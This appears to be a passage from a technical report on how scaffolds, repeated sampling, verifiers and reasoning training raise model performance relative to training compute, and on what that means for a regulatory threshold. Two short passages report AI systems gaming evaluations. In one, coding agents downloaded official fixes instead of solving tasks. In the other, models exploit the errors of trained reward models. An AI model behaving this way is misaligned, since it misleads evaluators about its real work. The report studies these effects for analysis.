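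The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains large when the settings match. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The Provider Adapter's headline score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 against $26,000, whereas LATS used a large amount of inference compute to achieve its gain.

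OpenAI had described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming a low score on the test, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same explanation.

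It is debatable whether this counts as an enhancement. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so the Provider Adapter arguably just restores what the Standard harness removes. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same minimal conditions. But the higher score is surely the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know what users can get out of a model.

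TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's earlier 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. Going from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap, and changing Astra's harness accounts for the other 37. Sol with its memory restored still scored well below Astra without it, although the two scores come from different sets of games, one public and one semi-private.

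A third-party scaffold may have closed a gap of that size. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed every level using Strands' open-source toolkit. The model's official score is 30.16%. If the result holds up, an outside company made an older model equal to Astra without changing its weights. But the claim is Strands' own, the two scores may come from different sets of games, and a developer who can practise on the public games can fit the scaffold to them.

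### Comparisons on coding and research tasks

On ordinary software work, replacing one good scaffold with another makes little difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real problems in open-source programs. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Over a larger set of 445 tasks and four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

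There were exceptions, and they favoured different scaffolds. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue when a long reply hit the length limit. On the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model. Costs varied more than scores, by up to a factor of three or four for the same model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 longer coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared its own simple scaffolds with the model developers' scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It found no advantage for the developers' scaffolds with Claude Opus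 4.5 or GPT-5.

These results have limits. Most scores in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were above 90%, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. Some models may also have seen the solutions to SWE-bench tasks in training, in which case a scaffold would add little on those tasks. Tools can inflate scores in a similar way. When Liu and Han first gave the agents web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts, and Liu and Han had to discard those runs.

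Other studies report far larger effects. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) uses 39 tasks in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report the results. GPT-5.4 got 51.3% right in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 got 100% in CORE-Agent and rather less in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The older GPT-5 scored 84.6% in Codex, well above GPT-5.4's score in CORE-Agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists gaps of 34 to 48 points between scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and usually a specialised one too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in the general one.

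Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard and concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. In the best cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost. Most of the disagreement with the 0.3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* probably comes from what each study compared. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes the model write Python for every action, and the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely. The coding studies compared mature products that were all adequate. Replacing a poor scaffold with an adequate one can improve performance more than several model releases, but switching from an adequate scaffold to the best available often makes no measurable difference.

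mini-SWE-agent is free and tiny, so developers can have an adequate coding scaffold at once, whether their models are above or below the threshold. When a larger and a smaller model both use it, it raises both scores and does little to help the smaller model catch up.

### Do stronger models gain less?

Testing the two claims properly requires models that differ in little but strength, and scaffolds that differ in one part at a time. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in their own scaffold and switched its parts on and off. One part made the model keep a written plan. Another gave it ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, in place of a bare command line. A third managed memory by shortening or summarising old material so that the conversation fitted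 into the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The table gives the change in the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, calculated from their results.

| Part added | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion | 550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Ready-made tools | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
| Memory management, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 |
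| Memory management, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 |

The first two rows support the claim that stronger models have less need for simple scaffolds. Planning and ready-made tools helped the smallest model a lot, but the largest model did slightly better without them. Liu and Han saw something similar when they removed Claude Opus 5's file-editing tools or its command line. In both cases, its score on the 45 hardest tasks stayed within one task of its usual score.

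The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Memory management is fairly simple, yet the largest model gained most from it, probably because it works for longer. With the wider context window, its median run lasted over 70 turns, against about 40 for the smallest model, so it filled the window more often. This fits the results from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra gained more points from better memory than the weaker Sol did. It also suggests that it may be better to classify scaffolds by whether training can replace them than by how complex they are. Training can teach a model to plan and to use a command line, but it can't give the model room for a conversation that no longer fits or access to a debugger it isn't connected to, and a stronger model has more use for both.

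This distinction rests largely on one family of models, and even within that family it should be drawn cautiously. Fan and colleagues also tested a Mistral model with 128 billion parameters, which solved more SWE-bench tasks than the largest Nemotron. Without the ready-made tools, it lost 23 points on SWE-bench but gained nearly 7 on a set of command-line tasks. A model's need for a tool seems to depend on what its developer trained it to use as well as on its overall strength. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Training can therefore build a scaffold's methods into a model while making the model more dependent on that scaffold.

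There is less evidence on complex scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough, and that none of four early agent designs could manage the harder tasks in a test of autonomous replication, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The most direct recent test is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds with more structure, on questions that need web searches and file reading. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This roughly held among Anthropic's models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points.

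That result gives the second claim only limited support. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Starace switched off the models' reasoning, and that reasoning may be what lets a strong model do without outside planning. GPT-5.5, another flagship model, showed a gap of only 6 points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter at least as much in future as they do now, but they present this as their own view, and their data cover too short a period to test it.

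Fan and colleagues' results also offer a rough test of whether a scaffold can lift a small model past a larger one. With the 128,000-token window, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron never solved more than 26% of the tasks in any version of the scaffold, while the 120-billion-parameter one never solved fewer than 40%. With the 32,000-token window, the 550-billion-parameter model solved only 6.4% without memory management, while the smallest model solved over 20% with it. By the method of the previous section, that would count as a very large compute-equivalent gain, but almost all of it would come from running the larger model in a scaffold that cut it off partway through its work.

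## Repeated sampling, search and selection

The LATS scaffold uses much of its extra inference compute to let the model retry the same problem. The simplest version of this idea, which needs hardly any scaffold, is to ask the model the same question many times and keep one of the answers.

The answers differ because a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token and nearly every attempt produces the same answer, so repeated sampling needs a higher temperature.

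### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%. Pass@300 is about 95%. If p is zero, pass@k is zero for any k, but when p is small and positive, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach 63%, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts.

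A benchmark's average score rises more slowly than this because its problems vary in difficulty. The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks on which a model solves 10% of problems on the first attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has p = 10% | Four equal groups with p = 30%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 42% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

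In the mixed benchmark, the easy problems are soon solved, and further attempts at them are wasted. Pass@k is a concave function of p (each extra point of p adds less than the one before), so its average over unequal problems is always below its value for a problem with the average p. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 24 and 32 points to the mixed benchmark score, so the score plotted against attempts on a logarithmic axis is close to a straight line, although no single problem's pass@k follows such a line.

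Real benchmarks show the same effect. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, on real software faults from SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. If all the faults had been equally hard, it would have solved 58% with five attempts at each, but it solved 29.6%. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56%.

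### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

That was one of five tasks in the study. On the other four, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Two of these tasks used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, the sets of word problems that Google used to test Minerva. In the third, the models had to prove 130 maths problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The fourth was CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

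The main measure was coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, which is pass@k averaged over problems. To estimate it, the researchers generated N answers per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the fraction of all possible groups of k answers that would include at least one correct answer. Putting the observed success rate into the formula above would underestimate coverage on average.

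OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models on all five tasks when each model had one attempt, but all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. Smaller models often gained the most. Google's Gemma 2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

The Pythia result probably overstates the model's ability. Coverage on word problems depends only on the final answer, and many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so 10,000 attempts will hit some of them by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but that check doesn't cover the Pythia model, which is a fiftieth of the size and was tested on harder problems. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess is much less likely,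 none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data had too little code.

For most models and tasks, a simple formula described coverage c fairly well:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data, so coverage approaches 100% as k grows. The fit was poor for Llama 3 8B on the Lean proofs. On a logarithmic axis, the curves for models in the same family had nearly the same shape but started at different points. This suggests that a smaller model needs a roughly fixed multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

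### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere in the pile, but the user still has to pick it out.

Automatic checking is the most reliable way to do this. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and unit tests compare a program's output with the expected output. Where such checks exist, higher coverage directly raises performance, often cheaply. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault in the same scaffold cost $39 with GPT-4o and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both solved fewer faults. At the DeepSeek price, 250 attempts would cost $1.80 per fault.

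The 56% score still overstates what a user would get, because the benchmark's own tests selected the successful attempts. A programmer fixing a new bug would have to write those tests first. Tests can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, Brown and colleagues got different results when they ran the tests twice on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

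AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests in 2022, had only incomplete tests for checking its programs. According to Davidson and colleagues, it discarded every program that failed the examples printed with the problem. A separately fine-tuned model then wrote more test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on them. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups, and the problem counted as solved if any of the ten was right. A 300-million-parameter version with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand samples. Training the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the extra samples above 100. Each of the smaller model's samples took about a thirtieth of the compute, but it drew a thousand times as many, so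 it used roughly 33 times as much inference compute in total if the programs were of similar length.

Majority voting doesn't require tests, but it does require answers that a computer can compare. It works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer will win the vote when the mistakes are scattered, but it will lose if 40% of the attempts make the same mistake, and more samples make that loss more certain. Voting therefore can't use rare correct answers, which account for most of the extra coverage. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, accuracy with the method that improved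 most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Trained verifiers and their limits

A trained verifier can in principle pick out a rare correct answer, because it judges each answer separately. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 GSM8K problems, stopping early so that its answers stayed varied.
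2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each of those problems, and software labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second copy of the model to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned but had no verifier. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size, and Davidson and colleagues later estimated its CEG at above 26. Training the verifier added about 0.05% to the training compute. Writing and judging 100 solutions took 200 times as much inference compute as one answer from the smaller model, and about seven times as much as one answer from the larger model.

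Part of the gain may have come from fairly superficial judgement by the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large one, and took this as a sign that the verifier relied on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

A short calculation shows how a verifier's mistakes limit the gain. Suppose it accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the user picks an accepted answer at random. With many samples,

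chance of a correct pick ≈ p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Drawing more samples doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts then yield about ten correct answers and ten accepted wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct about half the time. Ten thousand attempts give the same proportion. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of being correct, the chance that an accepted answer is correct falls to about 9%. The same verifier is therefore much less useful on hard problems, which are the ones that need many samples.

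Always taking the highest-rated answer can be worse still, because performance may fall as the number of samples grows. Cobbe and colleagues' results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, as the system increasingly found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived this behaviour in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A predictor makes k noisy guesses at a number, and a judge favours guesses close to its own estimate. The error keeps falling as k grows if that estimate is good. If it is far enough off, there is a best value of k, beyond which extra guesses mainly bring the selected guess closer to the judge's wrong estimate. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of samples when small language models answered GSM8K questions and another model judged the answers.

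Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote among several of the highest-rated solutions than by choosing the single top-rated one. Using the top three to five worked best with 100 solutions, and using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200.

A training-compute threshold is therefore weakest for tasks whose results are easy to check reliably. Someone who wants to break into a computer can often try attacks on a copy of the target and see which ones work, so even a small model's rare successes are usable. Someone with a thousand proposed toxin recipes would have to test them in a laboratory or trust a fallible judge. Repeated sampling probably helps much less with the toxin, though none of these experiments tested either case.

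### Searching through partial answers

Sampling whole answers wastes compute when an early mistake ruins everything after it. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one in 1,024 complete attempts succeeds, so the model writes about 10,000 steps to get a correct solution. If a perfect checker could reject each wrong step immediately, the model would need about 20 steps.

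Game-playing programs have long used this kind of search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) contrasts IBM's Deep Blue with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Deep Blue used hand-written rules to examine over 100 million chess positions a second. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it needed to examine far fewer positions.

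Tree of Thoughts applies the same idea to language models. The model proposes several next steps, rates how promising each one is, and continues from the best. It beat both chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting on a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method used over 100 times as much compute as one chain-of-thought answer, but found too little data to calculate a CEG.

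Search has been harder to apply to language than to games. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that there are far more ways to continue a paragraph than a game of Go. It is also hard to tell whether half an argument will lead to a correct conclusion. An imperfect checker of steps has the same weakness as an imperfect checker of answers, and it may also discard the right path early on.

### Recursive self-aggregation

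Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, avoid scoring altogether. In recursive self-aggregation (RSA), the model reads several of its own solutions and writes a better one, which can combine correct steps from different attempts. In their main experiments it worked as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions independently.
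2. The software draws four of them at random and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes an improved solution. It does this 16 times, with a new draw each time.
3. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and step 2 repeats.
4. After ten rounds, the software picks one of the final solutions at random.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

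| Task | One answer | Model judges 160 answers | Majority vote over 160 | One answer revised for ten rounds | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.6 | 50.9 | – | 51.4 | 56.7 |
| Puzzle games | 53.9 | 56.4 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | 42.3 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 52.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 47.4 |

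RSA came first on every task except SuperGPQA, where voting suits the multiple-choice format. Its lead over voting on AIME is modest, because each competition has only 30 problems and five points amounts to one and a half problems. The lead on HMMT is more convincing because the correct answer there is less often the most common one, so voting leaves more room for improvement.

The comparison with voting also favours RSA because it leaves out some of the compute RSA uses. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the methods by the number of answers written, about 160 each, but RSA also has to read four earlier solutions before writing each new one. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing it, so if all solutions are equally long, RSA uses between four and five times as much compute as voting. At the maximum answer length of 8,192 tokens, RSA would use around 5 × 10^16 FLOP per question,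 excluding attention, or a two-hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

RSA seems to work mainly by spreading good solutions the model has already found. On the maths tasks, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 stayed roughly constant from round to round, while average accuracy rose towards it. On LiveCodeBench that share fell by 6 to 8%, so some correct programs were lost. Venkatraman and colleagues treat this share as an upper limit on what RSA can achieve. A larger population raises the limit, but good solutions then take more rounds to spread.

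Goemans and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that inference compute can close the gap between small and leading models, because RSA let the 4-billion-parameter model perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini (high). They consider this a problem for governance because safeguards are harder to maintain on open-weight models, and much of current policy therefore depends on proprietary models staying ahead.

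Venkatraman and colleagues report that the small model matched, and in some cases beat, o3-mini (high) and DeepSeek-R1 on the kinds of task in the table, but they show this in charts and do not list the larger models' scores beside the small model's. The larger models ran without RSA, which improved every model the researchers tried it on. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute, so nobody can calculate a CEG from the comparison. The difference in model size may be a poor guide to the CEG, since developers now train some very small models, like the 600-million-parameter one in the European Commission's examples, on enormous amounts of text. None of the tasks involved long projects or tools.

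RSA also helps much stronger models. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. That beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own way of using extra inference compute, at about a tenth of the cost. As with a good coding scaffold, a smaller model may not catch up with a larger one if both use RSA.

How much a model benefits also depends on its training. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the Qwen model further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct single answers. With RSA, the resulting model did worse than the original on four of five tasks. When half of the training examples instead asked the model to combine four earlier solutions, it did clearly better than the original on four of the five. One of the improvements was in programming, although the training data contained no programming problems.

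## Reinforcement-learned reasoning

Repeated sampling uses extra inference compute for many short attempts at a problem, while a reasoning model uses it mostly for one long attempt, in which it checks its steps and sometimes starts again. At first, users got steps like these by asking for them in the prompt. From late 2024, developers trained models to produce them, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

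### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it often fails when it has to give the answer to a long calculation immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes worked solutions, which lead the model to write out its steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can break a long calculation into short ones.

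Davidson and colleagues estimated that this technique had a CEG of about 9 on some tasks with Google's PaLM models, but only 1.2 to 2 on most tests with later Anthropic models. Their estimate was above 67 for PaLM on an artificial task of joining letters from several words. The gain usually grew with model size, and each answer took up to ten times as much inference compute.

Prompting can only bring out steps that the model already tends to write, and the worked solutions come from people. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that would be most useful to learn from. DeepSeek instead let the model find its own way to solve problems and rewarded it for right answers.

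### Learning from graded attempts

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case.
2. A program grades each solution by its final answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each grade with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become slightly more likely and those in below-average solutions slightly less likely.

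The comparison in step 3 gives each solution a score called its advantage. If r is the solution's grade,

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which matters for whether this training can create new abilities.

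GRPO keeps training stable by limiting how much a single update can change a token's probability and by penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. An older method, PPO, also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute needed for that network.

The reward depends on the final answer, not the reasoning. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including tokens in mistakes that the model later corrected. If solutions that include a check are correct more often, training makes checking more common.

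DeepSeek graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules, such as comparing a numerical answer with the known one or running a program against tests. It avoided trained reward models for these tasks because a model under long training learns to exploit their errors. The same weakness made drawing large numbers of samples harmful with a fallible verifier, and it restricts the method mainly to maths, programming and logic, where answers can be checked by rule. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long.

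### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained the model with GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, or about 5.3 million solutions in all.

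During training, the average single-answer score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer without any instruction to write more. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both the length and the score jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand tidied solutions, many of them R1-Zero's own. It followed this with reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares R1-Zero with two stages of this process.

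| Test | R1-Zero | After the first few thousand examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of replies) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

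The model in the middle column does surprisingly well at maths. Training on a few thousand examples took V3-Base most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score, which suggests that V3-Base already had much of the ability. DeepSeek says that V3-Base had seen a large amount of mathematical text and code in pre-training, including many answers written by OpenAI's models and posted on web pages. It also says that V3-Base could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

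The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 used little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's at 100,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, or about 5%.

Those are shares of chip time, and the share of FLOP is probably smaller. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2N FLOP for generating each token and another 2N if a reference model processes it. Updating the weights takes the usual 6N, for a total of 10N. If R1-Zero's solutions averaged 10,000 tokens (a guess), its reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of pre-training. The gap between 0.6% and 3.75% is plausible because chips spend more time waiting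 for data when they generate text one token at a time. On this estimate, a training stage that multiplied the AIME score by five added less than 1% to the FLOP a regulator would count.

### Epoch AI's estimate

R1's gain is hard to convert into training compute, partly because DeepSeek had used an early version of R1 to help train the chat version of V3, so the two models cannot be compared cleanly. The best available conversion is for OpenAI's models. In August 2025, Epoch AI used the S-curve method described earlier to estimate how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

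The compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 for o1 at its high setting. Epoch repeated the calculation with two maths tests and several other pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred near 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

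The gain was also broader than with most earlier enhancements. Epoch compared reasoning and ordinary models across the tests in its database. The reasoning models did no better on only about 10% of the tests, and they scored over 5 points higher on most of the others. The exceptions included a creative-writing test and GeoBench, in which a model has to work out a photograph's location. Epoch suspects that tasks are harder to train for when they are hard to mark or depend on images, though it notes that reasoning models did well on a visual test and an open-ended writing test. Benchmarks mostly contain questions with clear answers, so the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help with real work.

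### How much comes from training and how much from longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", which lets it reason at length before answering. Epoch compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. The two gains multiply, so if they contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each would be a factor of about 3.2.

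The split probably credits training with too much of the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch's method attributes the first increase to training. If each doubling in length multiplies the gain by the same factor, counting that increase as longer output instead leaves a factor of about 2 from training and nearly 5 from longer output.

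Epoch has several doubts about its own estimates. OpenAI may have trained o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements other than reasoning training, which would make the gain look too large. The baseline has the opposite effect. OpenAI's pre-training methods improved as its models grew, so the fitted curve credits compute with some gains that came from better methods. The curve is therefore too steep, which converts a reasoning model's score into too little compute and makes the gain look too small. The tests may also have leaked into the training data. A CEG near 10 is a reasonable central guess for maths and science, but given these doubts, it would not be surprising if the true value were three times higher or lower.

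### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University argued that if most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, users have to pay for it every time they run the model. According to Ord, reinforcement learning made the first reasoning models somewhat better at a given length, but its larger effect was to let them make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Training cost rose by perhaps 1%, while the cost of an answer at full performance rose 30-fold.

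Second, Ord claims that more reinforcement learning brings poor returns. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing shows that each chart covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning compute raised it from 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this reasoning, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

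He found similar slopes elsewhere. In a later chart from OpenAI, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts.

The figure of 10,000 is a round number. A straight-line fit gives about 4,300 for the scores in the first chart and 7,400 for those in the second, while an S-curve gives about 11,000 and 4,500. All four estimates support the claim that reinforcement learning was much less efficient than inference on this test, but the data come from one company and mostly one kind of maths problem.

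The early gains took little extra compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the two stages had become equal by July 2025.

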